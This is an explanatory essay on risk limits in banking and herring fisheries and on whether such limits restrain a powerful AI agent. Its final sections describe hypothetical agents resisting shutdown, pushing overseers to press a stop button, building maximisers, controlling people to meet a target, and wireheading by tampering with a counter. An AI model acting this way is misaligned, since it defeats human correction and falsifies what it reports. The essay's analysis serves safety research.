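A goal is equivalent to maximising a utility function only if the feasible distributions it accepts are exactly those with the highest average utility. In the triangle, the distributions with the highest average utility always form a corner, an edge or the whole triangle. The household's goal gives a line segment that starts on an edge and runs into the interior, so no utility function over the number of apples reproduces it. Nearly all the policies on the segment lie in the interior, including the one with an SD of exactly 1.5, which is the household's limit, although the robot could go beyond it.

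If the household demands a mean of at least 6, the only option left is two packs every time, so the robot has to act as a maximiser.

The half-stocked market is another case in which the goal leaves one policy. Buying 23 apples on poor days and 29 on good days is what a robot would do if its utility were

−(x − 29)²

because it would get as close as possible to 29 each day. The household's order for an average of 26 therefore gives the same behaviour as maximising a utility function with an ideal of 29. If the market improves slightly and has 24 apples on poor days, the equivalence disappears. The maximiser now buys 24 or 29, with a mean of 26.5, which the household doesn't accept. The household's goal allows 24 and 28 instead. It also allows less regular purchases, such as 24 on poor days and a toss between 25 and 31 on good ones, with an overall SD of about 2.9. The spacecraft's fuel weight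 had the same weakness, since it matched the limit on the final spread only until conditions changed.

The average utility of a fair toss is halfway between the utilities of giving the treat to one child or the other for certain. It can't be higher than both, so no utility function over who gets the treat can make the mother strictly prefer the toss. A utility function can represent her preference if "the daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" counts as a different outcome from "the daughter gets the treat without one". Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to use this finer description or give up the axiom. The finer description makes her preference consistent with expected utility theory, but if every detail of a procedure can count as part of the outcome, the theory rules out very little.

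Heitzig similarly points out that any program that always gives the same output for the same input can be described as maximising a function that equals 1 for that output and 0 for all others. This works only because the function is defined to fit the program. He is concerned with agents that start with a function and search for the action that maximises it.

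## Banks and fisheries under quantile limits

By Weber's test, a quantile limit is one of the few rules a bank can reapply every day without contradicting itself. Banks have used such limits on their trading since the 1990s, and fisheries scientists use them to decide how many fish a fleet may catch. In both fields, people have good reasons to use all that the limit allows.

### Value-at-risk

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio exceeds with a given small probability over a given period. If a bank's ten-day VaR at the 99 per cent level is 50 million euros, the bank has a 1 per cent chance of losing more than 50 million in ten days. VaR is therefore a quantile of the loss distribution. A manager can set a limit on the VaR of each trading desk, and a regulator can require the bank to hold capital in proportion to its VaR.

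The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group in which central banks and supervisors agree on common standards. Its 1996 rules let large banks calculate their own ten-day VaR and required them to hold capital of at least three times its recent average. The rules took effect in January 1998.

Suppose a desk sells insurance against an event with a probability of 0.9 per cent. It collects 1 million euros and has to pay 100 million if the event occurs. At the 99 per cent level, its VaR shows no loss at all, because the event is rarer than 1 in 100. The same is true if the payout is a billion. The expected shortfall, the average result in the worst cases, does depend on the payout. In the worst 2.5 per cent of cases, the desk loses 99 million with probability 0.9 per cent and gains 1 million with probability 1.6 per cent, so its average loss is

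(0.9 × 99 − 1.6 × 1) / 2.5 = 35 million

With a payout of a billion, the average loss is 359 million.

For this reason, the Basel Committee proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Its new standard, published in 2016 and revised in 2019, uses the average of the worst 2.5 per cent of losses. At that level, expected shortfall is about the same as 99 per cent VaR when losses follow a bell curve, at 2.34 and 2.33 SDs above the mean. Expected shortfall is higher when the distribution has heavier tails. For Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of market returns, it is 2.91 SDs above the mean and VaR is 2.62, a difference of 11 per cent.

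National regulators have to write the standard into their own rules. By the end of 2025, Canada and Japan had done so, the European Union and the United Kingdom had postponed the change until at least January 2027, and banks in the United States were still using the VaR rules.

### An investor who uses up the allowance

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, study an investor who maximises expected utility under a quantile limit. The probability that the investor's final wealth falls below a set floor must not exceed a given level. They assume that the investor can trade continuously and can buy protection against any outcome at a market price.

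In one of their examples, an investor with logarithmic utility starts with 100 and must keep the probability of ending the year below 90 to at most 1 per cent. The interest rate is 5 per cent, and stocks earn 0.4 percentage points more than that for each percentage point of SD. Money is worth most after a crash, so protection against the worst outcomes is expensive. In this market, a contract that pays 1 euro only in the worst 1 per cent of outcomes costs about 2.6 cents, while one that pays only in the best 1 per cent costs about 0.3 cents.

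The limit treats 89 and 20 alike, since both are below 90. The cheapest way to satisfy it is to buy protection against moderately bad outcomes and leave uncovered the 1 per cent that are most expensive to insure. Basak and Shapiro prove that the investor does this for any utility function and starting wealth, as long as the limit is tight enough to affect the investor's choice.

To write down the result, let ξ be the price of 1 euro in a particular outcome, divided by the probability of that outcome. A high ξ means a bad market. Without a limit, the investor ends with 100/ξ. With the limit, final wealth is about

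- 89/ξ in good outcomes, where ξ is below 0.99;
- 90 in moderately bad ones, where ξ is between 0.99 and 2.23;
- 89/ξ in the worst 1 per cent, where ξ is above 2.23.

The investor pays for the protection by giving up about 11 per cent of final wealth in every outcome the protection doesn't cover, including the worst ones. As ξ passes 2.23, wealth drops suddenly from 90 to 40, while an investor without a limit would have 45.

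Basak and Shapiro therefore recommend limiting the expected loss instead. For every outcome below 90, they multiply the shortfall by its probability and by ξ, and they cap the sum. The sum is what it would cost to insure the investor against all remaining shortfalls, and in their example it may be at most 1. Their formulas give these results for the example:

| Limit | Chance of ending below 90 | Average wealth in the worst 1% |
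|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 40 |
| At most a 1% chance of ending below 90 | 1% | 35 |
| Expected loss of at most 1 | 3.3% | 65 |
| Never below 90 | 0 | 90 |

Every euro of loss counts towards this limit, so the investor buys some protection even against the outcomes that are most expensive to insure. In the worst of them, wealth is about 165/ξ, 65 per cent more than without a limit. The investor ends below 90 more often than under the quantile limit, but usually by much less.

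The quantile limit also reduces the expected loss, from 8.6 without a limit to 1.4. The cap of 1 is therefore stricter, but this explains little of the difference in the table, because with a cap of 1.4 average wealth in the worst 1 per cent would still be about 61.

For a broad class of utility functions, Basak and Shapiro prove that the average of the largest losses is at least as high under a quantile limit as without one. If the market falls during the year and the investor is close to the boundary of the uncovered outcomes, they hold more stock than an investor without a limit, in the hope of getting back to 90. When many investors do this, stock prices fluctuate more in falling markets and less in rising ones. Basak and Shapiro suggest that this may help explain the heavy losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998.

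Their result depends on prices moving without jumps. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added jumps to the model and found that the investor then shifts towards full protection, which makes the problem less severe.

An agent may also ignore the size of large losses because it doesn't have to bear them. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, give the example of an AI assistant whose conversation ends if the user's satisfaction score falls to zero. The score is 10, and the assistant has one answer left. A moderate answer adds 10 with probability 0.9 and subtracts 20 otherwise. An extreme answer adds 10 with probability 0.95 and subtracts 100 otherwise. The moderate answer is better for the user, with an average gain of 7 compared with 4.5. But the assistant can't lose more than the 10 points it has, so its own average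 gains are 8 and 9, and it gives the extreme answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues compare this with limited liability, under which a bankrupt company's owners don't have to pay its remaining debts.

### Two loans that pass separately and fail together

Suppose a bank makes two loans of 100, each with a 4 per cent chance of a total loss, and the losses are independent. Each loan passes a test that allows at most a 5 per cent chance of any loss. The chance that at least one of them fails is

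1 − 0.96² = 0.0784

or 7.84 per cent, so the two loans together fail the same test. At the 95 per cent level, each loan has a VaR of 0, but the pair has a VaR of 100.

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have. One of them is subadditivity, which requires that the risk of two positions together be no greater than the sum of their separate risks. VaR doesn't have this property, and expected shortfall does. In the worst 5 per cent of cases, each loan loses 80 on average. For the pair, both loans fail with probability 0.16 per cent, and exactly one fails in the remaining 4.84 per cent, so the average loss is

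(0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100) / 5 = 103.2

This is well below the sum of 160.

A bank that follows the 5 per cent test has a reason to concentrate its risks. If it lends all 200 to one borrower, the chance of a loss is 4 per cent and the bank passes, but a default would lose the full 200. Its expected shortfall would rise from 103.2 to 160. The bank could also move the loans into separate subsidiaries, each of which would pass.

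Danielsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005), however, found in *Subadditivity re–examined* that VaR is subadditive for most practical applications, and concluded that subadditivity alone is no reason to choose a more complicated measure. With Gaussian losses, for example, VaR is the mean loss plus a fixed number of SDs, and the SD of a sum is never greater than the sum of the SDs. The two loans violate subadditivity because each has a single large loss that is slightly too rare to affect its VaR. Selling insurance against rare events has the same effect.

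### An investor who wants a particular distribution

Berrada, Bossaerts and Ugazio (2024), in *Investments and Asset Pricing in a World of Satisficing Agents*, describe an investor who chooses the portfolio whose returns would be least surprising given the reference distribution the investor has in mind. This investor neither maximises a utility function nor obeys a limit. The method comes from control engineering, where a controller can adjust a machine until it behaves like a reference model.

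The investor mostly behaves like an ordinary optimiser but sometimes accepts risk without any extra return. Suppose the reference distribution is Gaussian with an SD of 10 per cent, a bond pays a certain 3 per cent, and a stock also returns 3 per cent on average, with an SD of 20 per cent. A cautious optimiser would buy only the bond. If surprise means the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference distribution, the investor instead puts half the money in the stock, because the bond alone would vary too little and an even split gives exactly the reference SD of 10 per cent.

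### A floor under a fish stock

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises governments on fishing in the north-east Atlantic. For many stocks it defines a limit called Blim, a weight of mature fish below which the stock is likely to produce fewer young. ICES's *Criteria for defining multi-annual plans as precautionary* makes the probability of falling below Blim the test for every fishing plan evaluated since 2013. For most stocks, this probability must not exceed 5 per cent. A similar criterion applies to short-lived species.

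A plan runs for many years, so the scientists also have to decide how to count the probability over time. ICES workshops use three measures:

| Measure | Meaning | Result if each year has an independent 4% chance, over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk 1 | Average of the yearly probabilities | 4% |
| Risk 2 | Probability of at least one year below Blim | 46% |
| Risk 3 | Highest of the yearly probabilities | 4% |

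Risk 1 can be low even when one year is dangerous. If the probability is 3 per cent in 14 years and 20 per cent in the remaining one, Risk 1 is only 4.1 per cent, while Risk 3 is 20 per cent. Risk 2 is never lower than Risk 3, and the gap between them depends on how outcomes in different years are related. Fish stocks recover slowly, so bad years tend to come together, which keeps Risk 2 below what it would be if the years were independent.

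ICES normally requires Risk 3 to be at most 5 per cent. Stockholm University's *ICES headline advice does not suffice for sustainable fisheries* quotes ICES advice from April 2024 that applies the same cap to "any single year" of long-term simulations. For a different purpose, ICES's *WKGMSE Report 2013* considered a test under which a plan could count as consistent with the best sustainable yield if the probability of fishing too hard, taken over all years together, was below 50 per cent. The report notes that such a plan could still have a high probability of overfishing in some years.

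Some stocks can't meet the limit whatever the fleet does. ICES's *WKREF2 2022* (2022) discusses stocks that have more than a 5 per cent risk of falling below Blim even without fishing.

The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) has used a goal with several such clauses. The probability that the stock falls below Blim must not exceed 10 per cent, and neither must the probability that it declines by 25 per cent or more in five years. For one type of rule, the probability of overfishing must be at most 30 per cent. A plan that reached all three limits could have up to a 50 per cent chance of at least one of these events. Within these limits, managers aim for a high average catch that doesn't vary too much from year to year.

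### Ten acceptable rules for North Sea herring

The European Union, Norway and the United Kingdom asked ICES for a long-term rule for catching herring in the North Sea. Berges, Hintzen and colleagues (2025), in *Workshop on Management Strategy Evaluation for North Sea Herring (WKMSEHerring)*, tested rules with two settings, a target rate of fishing and a trigger level for the stock. If the spawning stock is at or above the trigger, the fleet fishes at the target rate. Below the trigger, the rate falls in proportion:

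F = F_target × (spawning stock / trigger)

F is the rate of death from fishing. If nothing else killed the fish, a rate of 0.34 would remove about 29 per cent of them in a year, and a rate of 0.21 about 19 per cent. With a target of 0.34 and a trigger of 1.7 million tonnes, the rate would be reduced to 0.17 if the stock were 0.85 million tonnes. While the stock is at or above the trigger, the total catch also may not fall by more than 20 per cent or rise by more than 25 per cent from one year to the next.

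The team simulated 25 years of fishing, from 2024 to 2048. In each simulated year, a model of the real stock produced imperfect catch and survey data. The assessment model that ICES uses estimated the stock from these data, the rule turned the estimate into a permitted catch, and the fleets took that catch from the simulated stock. The model of the real stock had seven versions, with different assumptions about how many young fish appear and how many fish die of natural causes.

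Ten rules along the edge of the acceptable region met the 5 per cent limit in the long term, from 2034 to 2048. Three of them show the range:

| | Low trigger | Middle | High trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, million tonnes | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Target rate | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Average rate achieved | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Risk 3 | 4.1% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| Spawning stock, million tonnes | 1.49 | 1.39 | 1.33 |
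| Average yearly catch, tonnes | 358,000 | 367,000 | 372,000 |
| Average change in catch between years | 9.9% | 13.5% | 18.5% |

A manager who maximised the catch within the risk limit would choose the high trigger, the highest the request allowed. Compared with the low trigger, it raises the average catch by only 4 per cent but makes yearly changes in catch 87 per cent larger and leaves 11 per cent fewer spawning fish. The stock would also be below the trigger so often that the fleet would rarely fish at the target rate. Berges and colleagues argue that stable catches should be central to the choice. The quantile limit allows that, just as the apple goal allows the robot to choose among acceptable policies.

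A rule can meet the limit in the long term but exceed it earlier. Two of the ten rules, with triggers of 0.9 and 1.0 million tonnes, had risks of 5.1 and 5.2 per cent in the first five years.

The overall risk is also an average over different models of the stock. The team ran each of the seven versions 1,000 times and counted the basic version three times, so each of the other six had a weight of one ninth. In one version, good and bad years for young fish tended to come in long runs. The risk was far higher under this version than under the others, but their lower risks offset it in the average. If the risk under all the others were zero, a model with a weight of one ninth could have a risk of 45 per cent and the average would still be only 5 per cent. Berges and colleagues therefore recommend looking for indicators that would show whether the real stock has begun to behave like the riskiest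 version, since it would then need more cautious management.

### A small risk every week

A household that sends its robot out every week may give it a 5 per cent chance of a shortage on each trip. If the robot uses the whole allowance every time and the trips are independent, the chance of at least one shortage in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93

The household would average 2.6 shortages a year. This is tolerable for apples, but the household's clause about the number of people alive has the same 5 per cent allowance.

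To keep the chance of any shortage in the year to 5 per cent, the household would have to allow only about 0.1 per cent per trip, which is the yearly limit divided by 52. This division keeps the yearly risk within the limit even if the trips are not independent, and the spacecraft's planner could divide its total risk among several limits in the same way. The household could instead set one limit for the whole year and have the robot keep track of how much of it remains.

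The effect is the same when the risks occur at the same time instead of one after another. If a bank has 52 trading desks, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of exceeding its loss limit on a given day, it should expect at least one breach on 93 per cent of days. If one market crash can push all the desks over their limits, breaches occur on fewer days, but more desks exceed their limits at once.

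### Checking a tail limit

Someone who buys a shopping robot may want evidence that its chance of a shortage really is at most 5 per cent. Suppose the buyer watches n independent trips and sees no shortage. If the true chance were 5 per cent, such a clean record would have a probability of 0.95ⁿ, and if the true chance were higher, the probability would be lower still. For 95 per cent confidence, the buyer needs

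0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest such n is 59, which means more than a year of weekly shopping. If one shortage occurs during the test, the number rises to 93. Stricter limits need far more data:

| Claimed chance of a breach | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| At most 5% | 59 |
| At most 1% | 299 |
| At most 0.1% | 2,995 |

Roughly, the buyer needs 3 divided by the claimed probability. The calculation also assumes that conditions don't change during the test.

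Bank regulators use a similar check on VaR, called backtesting. Under the Basel rules, a bank compares its one-day VaR at the 99 per cent level with its actual results on the last 250 trading days. If the model is right, losses should exceed the VaR on 2.5 of those days on average. Up to four breaches put the bank in a green zone, five to nine in a yellow zone and ten or more in a red zone. Under the 1996 rules, the multiplier used to set the bank's capital requirement rose from 3 towards 4 in the yellow zone and reached 4 in the red zone.

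This test produces many errors in both directions. If breaches are independent from day to day, a correct model has about an 11 per cent chance of leaving the green zone. A model whose true breach rate is 2 per cent, twice what the bank claims, has a 44 per cent chance of staying in it. A correct model has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of landing in the red zone.

The Basel Committee kept using quantiles for backtesting after it adopted expected shortfall to set capital requirements. The worst 2.5 per cent of 250 days is only about six days, which is little data for estimating an average that one extreme loss can dominate. Counting breaches is simpler, but it ignores their size. The investor with the quantile limit would pass such a test, because they end below the floor in exactly the permitted 1 per cent of cases.

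Fisheries scientists would have to wait even longer for a direct test, because they get only one result a year. The herring records begin in 1947, but the years are not independent, and both the fishery and the sea have changed since then. Simulations can provide thousands of results, but their estimates also have a margin of error. With the weights that Berges and colleagues used, the standard error of an estimated 5 per cent risk is about 0.3 percentage points, so the two rules with an estimated risk of 4.9 per cent may exceed the limit even within the simulation.

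More runs would reduce this error but wouldn't correct a wrong model. In one comparison by Berges and colleagues, the simulated risk was substantially lower when managers knew the stock's true size than when they had to estimate it. A simulation that left out estimation errors would therefore make a rule look safer than it is.

ICES's *Herring (Clupea harengus) in Subarea 4 and divisions 3.a and 7.d* (2025) advised a catch of at most 287,772 tonnes for 2026. WeAreAquaculture's *ICES recommends 30% reduction in North Sea herring quota for 2026* reports that the advice for 2025 had been 410,707 tonnes. The advice fell partly because the spawning stock had shrunk and partly because researchers had found that the old estimates behind it were not cautious enough.

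## The cauldron: whether such limits restrain a powerful agent

Fisheries scientists who find that a limit was too lax can lower the next year's catch, but people may not get a second try with a very capable machine. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) illustrates this worry with a scene from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and then can't stop it. The text is a write-up of a talk that Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave at Google. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had already used the cauldron example in a talk at Stanford, transcribed in MIRI's *AI Alignment*.

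### A modest goal with an open end

Soares imagines that Mickey gives the broom a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The broom looks through its possible actions, estimates the expected score of each and takes one with the highest expected score it can find. Because the score is always 0 or 1, the expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full.

The broom's score omits most of what Mickey cares about. In Soares's list of the missing terms, a flooded workshop scores −10, a death −1,000,000 and a funny result +0.2. Suppose the cauldron is full with probability 99.9 per cent, and one more bucket would raise that probability by 0.01 percentage points but raise the chance of a flood by 1 percentage point. The broom's expected score would rise by 0.0001, so the broom would fetch the bucket. On Mickey's scale, the expected score would fall by about 0.1.

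More buckets can always help a little, because the cauldron might leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. If each precaution halves the remaining chance of failure, the chance of success after n precautions is

1 − 0.001/2ⁿ

The nth precaution therefore adds 0.001/2ⁿ, which is never zero. The score has a ceiling of 1, unlike one that gives a point for every bucket, but the goal is still open-ended because the broom maximises a probability that it can always raise a little further.

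Nick Bostrom made the same point in *Superintelligence* with an agent that has to make an exact number of paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of one of the book's chapters, uses ten as the number. Once the agent seems to have made ten, it still gains more from checking the count than from stopping. Bostrom notes that the agent can never rule out a false memory or a hallucination, so it may keep building equipment for further checks.

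Mickey could subtract a small penalty for each precaution. With a penalty of 0.00001, the broom would stop after six, because the seventh adds only 0.000008. But this penalizes only the broom's effort, so a precaution that takes little effort but floods the workshop would still be worth taking.

### What changes at 95 per cent

Now suppose the goal is a probability of at least 95 per cent that the cauldron is full. A broom that has reached 99.9 per cent can stop, and so can the paperclip agent after one careful count. But neither has to stop. The broom could fetch another thousand buckets and still satisfy the goal, so the behaviour depends on how the agent chooses among acceptable policies.

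The floor also removes the incentive for extreme measures only if it is easy to reach. If a leak keeps the probability at 80 per cent with ordinary effort, the broom has to try harder, and until the probability reaches 95 per cent, it has the same reasons as a maximiser to take extreme measures.

An exact probability would be an odd choice here, because a broom required to fill the cauldron with a probability of exactly 95 per cent would have to leave it unfilled one time in twenty, however easy the job was.

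The floor also affects whether the broom lets Mickey switch it off. Soares argues that a capable maximiser would resist, since stopping makes it less likely to fill the cauldron. Suppose a broom left alone succeeds with probability 99 per cent. If Mickey has a 3 per cent chance of stopping it early, its overall probability of success is 0.97 × 0.99, or about 96 per cent, which meets the floor, so the broom has no need to interfere. If his chance is 10 per cent, the probability of success is about 89 per cent, which is below the floor, so the broom has to make a stop less likely or finish sooner.

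Mickey could count "stopped by Mickey" as an acceptable ending. When Soares makes a similar change to the maximiser's score, the broom gains an interest in the button, and tries to get Mickey to press it if suspension is easier than filling the cauldron. The floor removes this interest for a broom that can already reach 99 per cent. With the leaky cauldron it returns. If s is the chance that Mickey stops the broom, the goal requires

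s + 0.8 · (1 − s) ≥ 0.95

so s must be at least 75 per cent, and the broom has a reason to make a nuisance of itself.

Soares also describes adding a constant to the maximiser's score that makes both positions of the button equally good in expectation. This is equivalent to assuming that nobody will ever press the button. A broom with this score leaves the button alone but will approve an update that deletes it from the code.

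### The case against maximisation

SatisfIA's members start from two concerns. Artificial general intelligence, meaning machines able to take on almost any task, may be inevitable, and there may be no objective function that such a machine could safely maximise. They give four reasons for the second concern:

- People may never agree on moral truths that such a function could encode.
- Humanity has tried for a long time to settle its values and has not managed it.
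- Even an agreed function might be too hard to write in a form that a machine can compute.
- Nobody might be able to verify that the machine follows it.

They then ask readers to adopt six working hypotheses for the sake of argument:

- The agent must not maximise any function of the state or history of the world.
- Programmers must write its decision algorithm by hand, so that it can't emerge from training.
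- Research should begin with agents that already have a good model of the world and turn to learning later.
- Useful safety criteria exist that depend little on particular human values, such as how much the agent changes its surroundings.
- Designers can and should guarantee some aspects of its performance and behaviour.
- The algorithms should work step by step, since the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

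The first hypothesis leaves some room for optimisation. For example, an agent may maximise the randomness of its own policy within limits, because that is a property of the policy and not of the world. The second hypothesis excludes most of the learning agents and language models in use today. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives one reason to be this strict, which is that errors of approximation, estimation and optimisation prevent trained models from perfectly satisfying their objective. This applies to distributional goals too, as the GPT-2 models trained to write half their biographies about women ended up writing 29 to 38 per cent about women.

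Formal models support the argument that maximisation does damage. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a world with limited resources in which a person cares about several attributes and the agent's objective includes only some of them. If the agent optimises this incomplete objective indefinitely, the person ends up worse off. Updating the objective from time to time helps.

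Suppose Mickey's workshop has 10 units of resources, all in upkeep, and the broom can turn them into water one for one. With a units of water and b of upkeep, Mickey's satisfaction is √a + √b. The best split is 5 and 5, for a satisfaction of 4.47. A broom that maximises water converts all 10 units and leaves him at 3.16, where he started. A broom told to produce between 4 and 6 units leaves him with at least 4.45, provided it wastes nothing. The range removes the broom's reason to strip the workshop, but the goal doesn't protect the upkeep in any other way.

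Heitzig and Dima published two more models of damage from misaligned optimisation in July 2024, as an appendix to their posts. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves the stronger result that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a substitute for the true reward will cause a catastrophe, unless the substitute is specified with an astronomical number of bits. With fewer bits, the agent would do better to follow the best policy available without the substitute.

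These results are about maximisers. They show what an agent avoids by not maximising, but they don't show that a policy chosen from an acceptable set is safe.

### The apple clauses and a capable robot

If the goal is a mean of exactly 26 apples, more apples are no longer better, and the agent has much less reason to recheck its count. Suppose the paperclip agent only has to make ten clips on average, and it believes it has made 9, 10 or 11 with probabilities of 1%, 98% and 1%. The mean is already 10. A recount would change the agent's beliefs, but if it then left the clips alone, the mean would still be 10. An agent that maximises the probability of exactly ten clips would gain from a recount, because it could correct any mistakes it found.

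Requiring an exact mean still permits rare, enormous purchases, but the SD clause makes them very unlikely. Cantelli's inequality also bounds outcomes above the mean. Since 2,600 apples are 858 SDs above it, a robot that satisfies both clauses ends up with that many less than once in 700,000 trips. This strongly limits the number of apples, but it doesn't limit anything else the robot does.

Meeting the SD clause can require control over other people. In the formal version of the errand, set out in *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, the stock also changes when apples fall from the robot's hands, a thief takes some or a member of the household eats one. Suppose the shop's supply and the family's snacking each contribute an independent SD of 2.4. Together they give

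√(2.4² + 2.4²) ≈ 3.4

which is over the limit of 3. The robot has to reduce one of the two to 1.8 or less. It could order from the shop in advance, or it could lock the fruit bowl. A spacecraft that needs less spread than its last correction allows has to reduce the disturbances themselves, and for a household robot the disturbances include the family. The pressure ends at 3, however. A robot that minimised the SD would have a reason to lock the bowl even after the shop had confirmed the order.

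The quantile clause limits shortages in the same way as the broom's 95 per cent floor. Once the chance of 9 apples or fewer is below 5 per cent, the robot does not need to reduce it further.

### The survival clause read literally

The SatisfIA posts give the household's fourth clause, about surviving humans, as an example of a more demanding kind of goal. The example appears among generalisations that readers may skip. The posts don't propose it as a working safety rule, and it would be a poor one if taken literally.

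The limit is satisfied if the chance of ending with fewer than 8 billion people is below 5 per cent. How bad those cases are makes no difference, so a trip with a 4.9 per cent chance of human extinction passes. That amounts to about 400 million deaths on average, and the same risk is allowed again on every trip. The limit also allows deaths in the other 95 per cent of cases. About 8.2 billion people were alive in 2024, so a policy that was certain to kill 200 million of them would have passed.

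The clause also counts deaths from every cause. Suppose a nuclear crisis creates a 6 per cent chance that the population will fall below 8 billion this week, whatever the robot buys. Walking, taking the bus and staying at home would all violate the clause. A weak robot would find the goal infeasible and could report this. A robot powerful enough to influence the crisis would have to bring the risk below 5 per cent to meet its goal of buying apples. Similarly, if low birth rates brought the population below 8 billion, the robot would need to find a way to raise it.

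### Other ways to limit a catastrophe

Suppose the week ends with either 8.2 billion people or none. The table compares four possible clauses in three situations: an ordinary trip, a reckless trip and an ordinary trip during the crisis.

| Clause | Ordinary trip (0.001% risk) | Reckless trip (4% risk) | Ordinary trip in the crisis (6% risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% quantile of at least 8 billion | Passes | Passes | Fails |
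| 0.01% quantile of at least 8 billion | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Expected shortfall (worst 5%) of at least 7.9 billion | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Risk at most 0.01 percentage points above staying at home | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The tighter quantile rejects the reckless trip. If the household tightened it further, to one in a million, it would reject ordinary trips too, because the world's background risk in this example is ten times that. A stricter limit on total risk therefore gives a powerful robot more reason to intervene in the world. Such a limit also depends on probabilities that nobody can check by repeated trials.

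Expected shortfall takes account of how many people die in the worst cases. On the reckless trip, four fifths of the worst 5 per cent end with nobody alive, so the average is 1.64 billion. But a floor of 7.9 billion still tolerates a chance of extinction of

0.05 × (8.2 − 7.9)/8.2 ≈ 0.18%

or about one in 550. Like the quantiles, it holds the robot responsible for the crisis.

Only the limit relative to inaction holds the robot responsible for the risk it adds. This limit is easy to plan for because the risk of staying at home is a fixed number, so the limit is still a cap on a single average. It is a simple relative of the "impact measures" in research that Soares mentions, which are attempts to formalise the wish that a machine should have no large unforeseen consequences.

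This limit also has flaws. The household has to define inaction, and simply freezing can cause harm, for example if the robot has just put a pan on the stove. The limit also allows the robot to ignore a disaster it could easily prevent. Because the limit applies to net risk, a robot that lowers the risk of war by 3 percentage points is allowed to run an experiment that adds 3 percentage points of risk. Separate limits on each kind of harm would prevent some of these trade-offs, but only for the harms that somebody listed.

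### Harmful policies that pass

The same difficulty applies to the whole acceptable set. A robot can get 26 apples by buying them, stealing them or threatening the grocer, and the apple clauses don't distinguish between these policies.

Heitzig replies that the agent can choose among acceptable policies by safety criteria or at random. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system optimising an objective that involves only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values. Heitzig's approach avoids this danger, since a random choice, for example, has no tendency to push variables to extremes.

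How much protection this gives depends on how common harmful actions are. If one action in a hundred is harmful and the robot makes 20 random choices per trip, the chance of at least one harmful action is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

A random choice among everything a powerful agent could do may also differ greatly from a random choice among the things people normally do. Safety criteria can narrow the choice, but then the result depends on the criteria, which Dima and colleagues advise against optimising too hard.

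### Building a maximiser

An agent that doesn't maximise may still create something that does. Stuart Armstrong objected that a satisficer can easily reach its minimum by becoming a maximiser. Yudkowsky raised a similar problem for what MIRI calls mild optimisation, the search for a formal version of "don't try too hard". He argued that an agent that accepts any adequate plan may accept a plan to build a maximiser.

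The exact mean and the SD limit exclude some of these plans. A program that maximises the number of apples would violate both. But Bostrom's paperclip agent, with apples in place of paperclips, would maximise the probability of ending with exactly 26. It would almost always deliver 26, with an SD close to zero, and would satisfy every apple clause except that its mean would need a tiny correction.

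SatisfIA's members acknowledge in a footnote that a rule against maximising would need a companion rule against causing others to maximise, which they consider beyond the project's present scope. Such a rule would be hard to write. Soares notes that a broom could technically obey an order to suspend itself while a second program it had started kept filling the cauldron. He also warns that parts of a large system may maximise something of their own, such as the efficient use of memory, even if the system as a whole has a limited task.

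A penalty on disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the robot could make the future, would probably discourage the robot from building such a program, but only if the robot's model predicted what the program could do.

### A wrong model of the tails

All these clauses apply to probabilities that the agent calculates. Suppose the robot's model puts the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, but there is a one in ten chance that the model is wrong and the real risk is 50 per cent. The overall risk is

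0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%

so the trip fails even the lax survival clause, although by the robot's own model it passes easily.

A limit can also select for errors. Suppose the limit is a 5 per cent risk and 1,000 plans all have a true risk of 6 per cent, but the model's estimates err with an SD of 1 percentage point. About 160 of the plans will appear to meet the limit, all by mistake. A robot that picked the plan with the lowest estimate would do worse in one respect, because it would rely on an estimate of around 2.8 per cent. A threshold reduces this effect compared with optimisation but doesn't remove it.

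The household could require each clause to hold under several different models. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* lists world models with this kind of ambiguity as a possible extension. Adding models improves the protection but also makes it more likely that no policy passes under all of them.

### A bounded reward that agents still exploit

The agent also has to measure its results, and the measurement may diverge from what the household wants. SatisfIA's website cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The project rejects satisficing partly for this reason, because a satisficer still has an objective function in which more is better and only stops searching at some level. SatisfIA's members prefer goals such as keeping global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering world GDP, which they consider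 less prone to this problem.

A range is still a target, however, and recent experiments give reason for doubt. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tests a reward modelled on drives such as hunger. At each step the agent receives the reduction in its drive D:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

Over an episode, the intermediate drive values cancel, so the total reward is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. If a robot's target is 26 apples and it has 5, its drive is 21 and it can earn at most 21, however many it buys. Eating apples and replacing them earns nothing extra.

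The experiments tested whether this ceiling would keep a standard learning agent on its task, and it did not. Across tasks, agents learned to get the satisfaction signal without doing what the designers intended, which researchers call wireheading. For the apple robot, the equivalent would be tampering with the stock counter until it showed 26, which earns the same full 21 points as a trip to the market.

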